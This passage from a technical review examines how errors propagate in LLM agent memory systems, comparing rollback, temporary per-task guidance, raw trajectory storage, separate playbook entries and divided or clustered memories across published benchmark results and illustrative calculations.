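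However, when they repeated the final request with the repaired memory, 26.6% of these successes failed again. Redoing nearly every step cut this to 7.1%, but required 24 model calls per case instead of about 6. The method keeps a derived memory if at least one independent source supports it, so it kept 141 of 143. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about removing faulty descendants. Chae and colleagues also point out that one sound source is not enough for a conclusion that needs several.

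Rollback avoids the tracing problem by restoring an earlier version of the memory. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) saves a copy of the whole memory at every write and lets a user ask in ordinary language to return to an earlier point. Restoring the copy from before heuristic A would remove all seven entries in the table, but also everything else the agent had learned since. Google's Vertex AI can instead return a single memory to an earlier version, but that would leave B, C and D in place.

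Such features are still rare. Of the 435 works that *Always-On Agents* covers, 27 have some form of rollback, and all 27 date from 2025 or later. It is also harder to trace the influence of a heuristic than that of a fact, because a heuristic can be in the prompt without affecting what the agent does. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of record-keeping in agents, lists the ability to trace influence through summaries and consolidation as a requirement for recovery.

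### Guidance for one task at a time

Wang and colleagues avoid the problem of faulty descendants by not storing heuristics at all. Their system, Anti-Persistence, keeps trajectories and their outcomes. For each new task it retrieves similar past attempts and uses them in one of four ways:

- It puts them in the prompt unchanged.
- It has a model extract useful patterns of action from successes.
- It has a model write an overall plan based on successes.
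- It has a model write warnings based on failures, with one success for comparison.

The system chooses among these options by how well each has worked on similar tasks, and discards any guidance after the task.

In a constructed example, an agent has to heat an egg and put it on a table. In earlier attempts at similar tasks, it tried to heat a tomato without picking it up, put a potato on the table before heating it, and searched the cupboards for a microwave that was in plain view. A model turns these failures into three warnings, and the agent completes the task in six steps. The system then stores the steps and the successful outcome, but not the warnings.

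In the formula, η is zero because no new heuristic enters the memory. But a wrong warning could still lead to a faulty trajectory, and the system might base later guidance on that trajectory. The formula doesn't cover this route because q counts only exposure to stored heuristics.

Wang and colleagues tested temporary guidance alongside AutoRefine, using three models on three tests, for a total of nine settings. The table gives average success rates in percent.

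| What the memory keeps | Llama-4-Scout | Qwen3-Coder-Next | Gemma-4-31B | All nine settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.0 | 44.5 | 53.4 | 40.6 |
| Heuristics | 33.0 | 52.3 | 61.6 | 49.0 |
| Heuristics and trajectories | 25.3 | 55.1 | 67.6 | 49.3 |
| Trajectories | 35.6 | 59.6 | 65.2 | 53.5 |
| Trajectories, with temporary guidance | 43.9 | 67.5 | 68.2 | 59.9 |

Temporary guidance gave the best result in seven of the nine settings. Adding stored heuristics to trajectories lowered Llama-4-Scout's average by 10 points but raised Gemma's by 2, so the harm may depend on the model. Temporary guidance used almost as many model calls per task (9.3) as trajectories alone (9.5).

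The advantage also depends on the system's settings. On WebShop with Qwen3-Coder-Next, temporary guidance scored 54.0% with the default settings, and trajectories alone scored 50.7%. Wang and colleagues varied how many trajectories the system retrieved, how many past outcomes it consulted, and how quickly old outcomes lost weight. All eight alternative settings scored between 44.7% and 50.0%, below trajectories alone. On AlfWorld, the alternatives still beat trajectories alone, but by less than the default did. If the researchers chose the defaults after seeing these scores, the 59.9% average is probably too high.

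### Keeping or discarding the guidance

In a more direct test, Wang and colleagues compared their system with a version that stored its guidance for later tasks. Discarding the guidance gave better results in all four settings they tried. On AlfWorld, Llama-4-Scout scored 54.7% when the system discarded guidance and 26.7% when it kept it. The lower score was slightly below the model's score with no memory. On WebShop, the model scored 46.3% when guidance was discarded and 34.0% when it was kept. Discarding guidance helped Qwen3-Coder-Next less, by 3.3 points on AlfWorld and 6.7 on WebShop.

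This is good evidence that keeping guidance did harm in this system, but it doesn't show that errors in old guidance spread to new guidance. The agent may simply have followed old guidance that was wrong, or that suited one task but not the next.

Discarding guidance after each task can keep one mistake from affecting every task, but it doesn't make the model better at writing guidance. Suppose a model writes a wrong rule 20% of the time, and 36 tasks need a rule (the numbers are invented). If the system keeps the first rule, there is a 20% chance that all 36 tasks get a wrong one. If the model writes a new rule for each task, about 7 tasks will get a wrong one. The average number of tasks with a wrong rule is the same in both cases. If the mistake comes from the stored trajectories, though, the model may repeat it each time it writes a rule.

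*Beyond Retrieval* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also supports writing guidance once the task is known. The researchers collected 623 successful trajectories on web and app tasks, then made 2,391 new tasks by changing names, dates and other details in the original ones. For each new task, the system selected one past trajectory and gave it to the agent in one of three forms. On average, the agent succeeded on 38.4% of tasks without any memory, 47.9% with a summary written in advance, 51.6% with the full trajectory, and 62.3% with a short note written for the new task.

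The note gave the general procedure, the values to look up again, the conditions for reusing the procedure and a final check. When many details had changed, agents given the full trajectory repeated an outdated detail in 46.9% of tasks, compared with 10.9% for agents given the note. Li, Wang and colleagues used a fixed set of verified successes, so their results explain why guidance for a specific task helps but don't show whether it makes agents reproduce fewer errors.

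### Keeping raw episodes

Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested whether an agent needs to write lessons at all. They gave models one store for solved grid puzzles and another for general lessons, and compared three sets of rules over 400 steps:

- With forced consolidation, the model had to turn every batch of puzzles into lessons and could not keep the originals between rounds.
- With free choice, it could keep puzzles, delete them or turn them into lessons.
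- With no consolidation, it could only keep or delete puzzles.

Free choice generally gave better results than forced consolidation with both models tested, and no consolidation did at least as well as free choice. Models with free choice quickly filled the puzzle store, whether it held 50 or 100 items, and wrote few lessons. When the researchers supplied only those lessons, accuracy fell to the same level as with no memory. Forced consolidation both produced bad lessons and removed the originals, so either could explain its poor results. The comparison between free choice and no consolidation is more informative, because it suggests that the agent lost little by writing no lessons.

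Stored trajectories also did well on agent tasks. The table compares a prompt containing all the trajectories with the best of four results from methods that store lessons, including Dynamic Cheatsheet. Scores are in percent.

| Test and model | No memory | All trajectories | Best stored lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, Qwen3.5-27B | 66 | 73 | 76 |
| AppWorld, GPT-5-mini | 14 | 23 | 19 |
| AppWorld, GPT-5.4-mini | 52 | 59 | 57 |
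| AppWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68 | 66 | 74 |
| AlfWorld, GPT-5.4-mini | 54 | 90 | 85 |
| AlfWorld, GPT-5-mini | 52 | 81 | 60 |
| AlfWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79 | 92 | 83 |

Trajectories did better in five of the seven rows, even though the last column takes the best of four results. Both exceptions came from Agentic Context Engineering, which stores lessons as separate items. But with Claude Haiku 4.5, this method scored 74% without the true answers and only 60% with them. More information should not have hurt, so these scores probably vary a lot between runs.

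### The case for storing lessons

A store of raw trajectories grows with every task. Retrieval keeps the prompt short, but the agent has more and more records to search. Zhang, Lin and colleagues accept that agents will eventually need to condense their experience because of this growth. Pruning can slow it in the meantime.

Trajectories can also do harm without any heuristic, as they did when the driving and health-records agents stored every attempt. A system that stores raw attempts therefore still needs to check or prune them.

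Long trajectories are harder to use, too. In tests by Li, Wang and colleagues, a full trajectory of 5 to 10 actions raised the success rate by 18.4 points, compared with 14.2 for a summary written in advance. When the trajectory had more than 35 actions, it raised the rate by 2.9 points and the summary raised it by 4.6. The summary also did better when many details of the task had changed. *REM* (2026), which describes a memory for coding agents, cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which general procedures transferred to new tasks more reliably than detailed trajectories.

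Wang and colleagues acknowledge that discarding guidance loses reliable knowledge the agent could have reused, and suggest studying when outside verification would justify keeping guidance. The Game of 24 solver is a good candidate because a program can check each answer it produces. A rule about how to search an online store is harder to verify, and the agent may follow it through many failed attempts before anyone notices it is wrong.

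## Can a divided memory keep an error from spreading?

Dividing a memory can limit an error in two ways. If each lesson is a separate entry, the system can correct or delete a faulty one without rewriting the rest. If the system also sorts entries by kind of task and reads only those that match the query, a faulty entry reaches fewer queries. There is good evidence that separate entries preserve useful lessons, but very little that sorting them keeps errors from spreading.

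Suzgun and colleagues suggested dividing the memory by subject as an extension of Dynamic Cheatsheet. A system could keep one memory for combinatorics and another for physics, each with its own curator or search method. They thought this might "help isolate errors within their respective domains", but they didn't test it.

### Separate entries in one playbook

Zhang, Hu and colleagues designed Agentic Context Engineering to avoid the full rewrites that made Dynamic Cheatsheet's memory collapse. Its memory is a list of entries called a playbook. Each entry has an identifier, a short text, and two counters for how often a model marked it helpful or harmful. An update has four steps:

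1. The generator attempts the query with the playbook in its prompt and marks the entries that helped or misled it.
2. Another model call, the reflector, studies the attempt and any feedback, and draws lessons from them. It can refine the lessons over up to five rounds.
3. The curator turns the lessons into a few new entries.
4. Ordinary code adds these entries to the list and updates the counters. The system also removes near-duplicates by comparing embeddings, either after each update or when the playbook gets too long.

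A mistake by the curator can add a bad entry, but it doesn't change the text of the old ones. The counters are less reliable, because a model decides what is helpful. Since the whole playbook goes into the prompt, a faulty entry reaches every query until the system removes it.

On AppWorld, the playbook raised DeepSeek-V3.1's average score from 42.4% to 59.5%, compared with 51.9% for Dynamic Cheatsheet. That run started with a playbook built from training tasks; starting from an empty one, the method scored 56.1%. In a separate test, making the system rewrite the whole playbook at each update reduced the share of normal-difficulty tasks it completed from 76.2% to 67.3%, not far above the 63.7% it completed without memory. This is good evidence for keeping separate entries, although the benefit probably comes from preserving good text rather than limiting the spread of errors.

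Without reliable feedback, the results depended on the model. The table shows percentage accuracy on FiNER, the test of labelling items in financial reports, when the system had no access to the true answers.

| Model | No memory | Dynamic Cheatsheet | Agentic Context Engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 70.7 | 68.3 | 67.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.6 | 55.8 | 70.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 73.5 | 70.0 | 75.2 |
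| Llama-3.3-70B | 62.5 | 59.0 | 63.6 |

Dynamic Cheatsheet hurt performance with all four models, while the playbook hurt it with one. The playbook's separate entries may explain the difference, but so may its reflector, which Dynamic Cheatsheet lacks.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues came closest to testing containment when they told the reflector to write harmful lessons at regular intervals. Accuracy on FiNER was 78.3% with no harmful lessons, 76.1% when every fifth update was harmful, and 66.7% when every update was. The playbook therefore tolerated a lot of bad advice. But the other updates seem to have used the true answers, and they didn't run the same test on a memory that the model rewrites whole, so the result can't show whether keeping entries separate limited the damage.

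### Retrieving and editing single entries

Gu, Liu and Yen-Ko, in *Dynamic Ledger*, a Stanford student project that Suzgun mentored, also limited which entries the model reads. They built two systems:

- Strategic Chunk Retrieval embeds the text of each strategy and retrieves three for each query. The score is mostly similarity, with a small bonus for frequent use. The curator sees and rewrites only the retrieved entries.
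- Dynamic Ledger stores each strategy with the problem it came from and embeds the two separately. It retrieves the three closest strategies and the entries with the three closest problems, so the model reads up to six. The curator then issues commands to create, update or delete single entries. Gu and colleagues dropped the usage bonus because it favoured vague, general strategies.

The table gives accuracy in percent. IneqMath consists of problems about inequalities, and in DataSIR the model has to recognise sensitive information.

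| Test and model | No memory | Dynamic Cheatsheet, cumulative | Dynamic Cheatsheet, retrieval | Strategic Chunk Retrieval | Dynamic Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2020–2024, GPT-4o | 9.8 | 18.0 | 24.8 | 28.2 | 30.8 |
| IneqMath, GPT-4o | 48.0 | 47.0 | 47.0 | 53.0 | 58.0 |
| Equation Balancer, GPT-4o | 47.2 | 94.4 | 94.0 | 100 | 100 |
| DataSIR, GPT-5 | 87.0 | 84.0 | 87.0 | 75.0 | 91.0 |
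| MMLU-Pro engineering, GPT-4o | 53.6 | 46.1 | 51.6 | 53.6 | 51.6 |
| MMLU-Pro engineering, GPT-5 | 64.8 | 63.6 | 72.4 | 66.8 | 67.2 |
| MMLU-Pro physics, GPT-4o | 76.0 | 76.0 | 75.6 | 73.2 | 72.0 |
| MMLU-Pro physics, GPT-5 | 83.2 | 85.2 | 89.2 | 82.8 | 85.2 |

Dynamic Ledger did best on the first four tests, but the margins were small. On AIME, it solved eight more of the 133 problems than the retrieval version of Dynamic Cheatsheet. On MMLU-Pro, the retrieval version beat both new systems with GPT-5. Gu and colleagues attribute this to MMLU-Pro's questions, which mostly test knowledge and share few strategies.

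Strategic Chunk Retrieval lost 12 points on DataSIR. Gu and colleagues blame the search, because the text of a useful strategy often didn't resemble the question. The loss is unlikely to be due to chance, although the size of the test is uncertain. They report 400 problems on the project's web page but 100 in their written report.

In an appendix, they argue that one bad rewrite can corrupt a whole cheatsheet, while separate entries confine the damage to whatever the curator retrieved. Let ε(m) be the share of an entry's information that is lost when the curator handles m entries at once. Over T queries, an entry loses

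- T × ε(N) if the curator rewrites all N entries each time, and
- n × ε(κ) if it sees only κ retrieved entries, where n is the number of times it retrieves this one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an entry loses 0.5% of its original information in each full rewrite and 0.1% in each small one. Over 100 queries, it loses 50% if the system does a full rewrite for every query. It loses 1% if the system does small rewrites only when it retrieves the entry, and that happens 10 times.

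A divided memory protects a faulty entry as much as a good one. The curator can't correct or delete the entry until a query retrieves it, and even then has no true answer to check it against. The curator's prompt also requires at least one new or revised entry after every problem, so the system has to store something even from a wrong attempt. Gu and colleagues didn't measure how far errors spread.

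Reading fewer entries can raise accuracy even when no entry is wrong. GPT-4o solved 22.5% of AIME problems when researchers gave it a correct strategy for each one, but 15.8% when they added 50 strategies for other problems. A system that retrieves selectively may therefore score higher just because its prompts contain less irrelevant material.

### Branches for kinds of task

*RIZZ* (Goel, Vaidhyanathan and colleagues, 2026) divides the memory into parts called branches. For each query, a language model writes a two-part label, such as "complete-code-snippet" and "numpy-array". The system looks for a branch with the same or a similar label and creates a new one if it finds none.

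Each branch contains successful examples, if–then rules, and a list of common mistakes. After the model answers, a verifier scores the result, usually against the true answer. The system stores an example only if the score is high enough. It also counts how often each rule helped (H) and did harm (A), and ranks rules by

similarity × (1 + 0.3(H − A)),

where the part in brackets can't go below 0.3 or above 3. A rule with a similarity of 0.9 and two more harmful uses than helpful ones scores 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, so it ranks below an untested rule with a similarity of 0.5.

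The paper is inconsistent about how separate the branches are. Its discussion of related work describes playbooks for a single branch, a family of branches and the whole system, with the condition that a rule should spread widely only if evidence from several branches supports it. But the equations include no step that applies this condition. Every query can retrieve rules and successful examples from all branches, and only the common mistakes stay local to a branch. A faulty rule could therefore reach any query that resembles it.

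With Claude Haiku 4.5, RIZZ scored higher than no memory on all four main tests:

- from 60.1% to 63.4% on StreamBench, a mixture of diagnosis, coding and factual questions;
- from 63.7% to 70.6% on TRACE, a set of eight varied tasks;
- from 35.2% to 40.0% on τ-Bench, which simulates customer service;
- from 20.2% to 48.4% on LongMemEval-S, which tests recall of long conversations.

Agentic Context Engineering scored far lower on three of these, largely because its playbook outgrew the model's prompt limit. On τ-Bench, where the playbook fit, it scored 37.0%.

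The branches account for little of the gain. The full system scored 50.5% on 1,000 TRACE items with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 48.5% with a single branch and 43.9% without the verified lessons in its prompt. Three repeats of the full system on a smaller sample differed by up to 1.5 points, so the 2-point benefit of branches could partly be noise.

Goel and colleagues report "no cross-contamination" on TRACE, meaning that queries from different tasks were routed to different branches. They didn't plant a faulty rule or count the errors it caused elsewhere.

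Even strict separation would have contained errors less well than the system's 79 active branches suggest. On StreamBench, 43% of queries went to one branch and another 25% to the next two. If faulty entries arise in proportion to traffic, the average faulty entry would reach at least 0.43² + 2 × 0.12² = 21% of all queries, compared with 20% if traffic were split evenly among five branches.

### Groups based on probability

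Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptation of Reasoning Strategies with Bayesian Nonparametric Memory*, used statistics instead of labels to form the groups. Each group is a cloud of strategies in embedding space, and the number of groups can grow. In the basic version of their model, a new strategy with embedding e belongs to

- existing group k with a probability proportional to nₖ × pₖ(e), where nₖ is the size of the group and pₖ(e) measures how well the strategy fits it;
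- a new group with a probability proportional to γ × p₀(e), where γ controls how readily new groups form and p₀ is a broad default cloud.

In an invented example, group A has 30 strategies and a fit of 0.2, group B has 5 strategies and a fit of 0.6, and the new group has γ = 5 and a fit of 0.02. The weights are 6, 3 and 0.1, so the probabilities are 66%, 33% and 1%. Group A ranks first because it is larger, although group B fits three times as well. The system starts a new group only if the new group's probability exceeds 50%. The full version uses one set of groups for both mathematics and physics but weights them differently for each subject.

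For each query, the system picks the five most probable groups and shows the model one representative strategy from each. With Qwen3-32B, the memory began with 133,279 strategies in 64 groups, so at most 64 strategies were initially eligible to appear in prompts. This probably keeps isolated bad strategies out of prompts. A common error could still become its group's representative, and common strategies also make a group larger and more likely to be chosen. The system collects strategies whether or not the answer was right, and it cannot discard them.

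The clearest comparison tested two ways of choosing five strategies for each prompt from the same library. Compared with a plain similarity search, grouping raised Qwen3-32B's score from 75.6% to 77.8% on AIME 2025, from 17.8% to 22.3% on hard problems from Omni-MATH, and from 21.7% to 27.0% on PhysReason, a physics test. Some of this gain may come from variety, since a plain search can return five versions of the same strategy. When the system also updated its memory during the test, the scores rose to 82.2%, 26.6% and 31.3%, compared with 78.9%, 23.2% and 26.0% for Agentic Context Engineering.

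These are all measures of accuracy. *Controlled Memory Interference in Continual LLM Agents* (2026) explains that an overall score isn't enough because it doesn't identify which relationship between memories caused an error, or whether the failure came before or after the model received the right entry. To measure containment, a researcher could plant a faulty entry in one part of a memory, count the extra errors in every part, and repeat the test with an undivided memory. None of the projects above did this.

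### One faulty entry, with and without division

A calculation can show what such a test might find. Suppose a system receives 500 queries, 100 of each of five kinds, and one entry in its memory is faulty. Reading that entry lowers accuracy by 30 percentage points on queries of its own kind and by 10 points on the others. (The numbers are invented.) If the whole memory goes into every prompt, the entry costs

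100 × 0.3 + 400 × 0.1 = 70 correct answers.

We now split the memory into five parts, one for each kind of query, and assume that 10% of queries go to a wrong part, spread evenly over the other four. The part with the faulty entry receives 90 queries of its own kind and 10 of other kinds. The 50 misrouted queries also miss the lessons meant for them, which we assume are worth 10 points.

| | Shared memory | Five parts, perfect routing | Five parts, 10% misrouted |
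|---|---|---|---|
| Queries of the same kind that read the entry | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Other queries that read it | 400 | 0 | 10 |
| Answers lost to the faulty entry | 70 | 30 | 28 |
| Answers lost to missing lessons | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Total lost | 70 | 30 | 33 |

Dividing the memory more than halves the loss, but only because the faulty entry also harms other kinds of query. If it harmed only queries of its own kind, the shared memory would lose 30 answers and the divided one 32. The advantage also shrinks if the shared memory already uses a similarity search. If that search returned the faulty entry for only 40 of the 400 other queries, the shared memory would lose 34 answers, close to the divided memory's 32.

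A stronger argument for dividing the memory is that it can keep a faulty entry from affecting what the system stores in other parts. If each query writes to the same part it reads from, the system stores any attempt the faulty entry influenced in that part, even when the query was sent there by mistake. Someone who finds the error then has to check one part instead of five. RIZZ lacks this guarantee because its queries can read rules from one branch and store results in another.

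Of the 355 failures that Lee and colleagues traced, 41 came from valid entries that didn't fit the task and another 70 from wrong entries. As a rough estimate, perfect sorting might prevent most of the 41. It would limit the reach of the wrong entries but wouldn't correct them.

### The costs of division

Routing errors can lower the score by more than dividing the memory raises it. When Goel and colleagues replaced Claude Haiku 4.5 with GPT-4.1 as the model that assigns labels, the score on a TRACE sample fell from 59.3% to 52.2%, a drop over three times as large as the measured benefit of having branches.

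It can also be hard to tell in advance which lessons a task will need. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) studied coding agents that used memories from other kinds of coding task. Having a language model pick the three most helpful of 20 candidate memories worked worse than a plain similarity search, probably because an agent's needs become clear only as it works. The paper suggests routing by domain as one possible remedy, but a router that chooses before the agent starts would face the same problem.

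Dividing a memory into small parts also leaves less evidence about each entry. If a shared rule has 40 recorded uses and succeeds half the time, the standard error of its success rate is 8 percentage points. If five parts each keep a copy and the uses are split evenly, each copy has 8 uses and a standard error of 18 points, which is too imprecise for most pruning criteria.

Small branches may have hurt RIZZ on DS-1000, a set of 1,000 coding problems. RIZZ split the problems across about 40 branches, most with fewer than ten examples, and scored 46.7%, compared with 53.6% without memory. Goel and colleagues merged the branches by programming library, but the score didn't recover, so small branches may be only part of the explanation.

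The last drawback of a strictly divided memory is that useful lessons no longer reach other kinds of task. Ramji and colleagues give the example of modular arithmetic, which helps in number theory and also in physics problems where a system repeats at its boundaries. *Use and Disuse* measures such transfer by comparing agents that begin a new kind of task with their old memory to agents that begin with an empty one. Only the paper's own method and Agentic Context Engineering gained from the old memory in both transitions tested, so transfer is possible but unreliable.

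The promotion scheme that Goel and colleagues describe would be a compromise, because it would keep each rule local until the rule had worked in several branches. If a bad rule has a 20% chance of looking useful in each of three independent branches, it has a 0.8% chance of looking useful in all three. The chance is much higher if the same evaluator makes the same mistake in every branch. Good rules would also take longer to spread, especially where most branches receive only a few queries.
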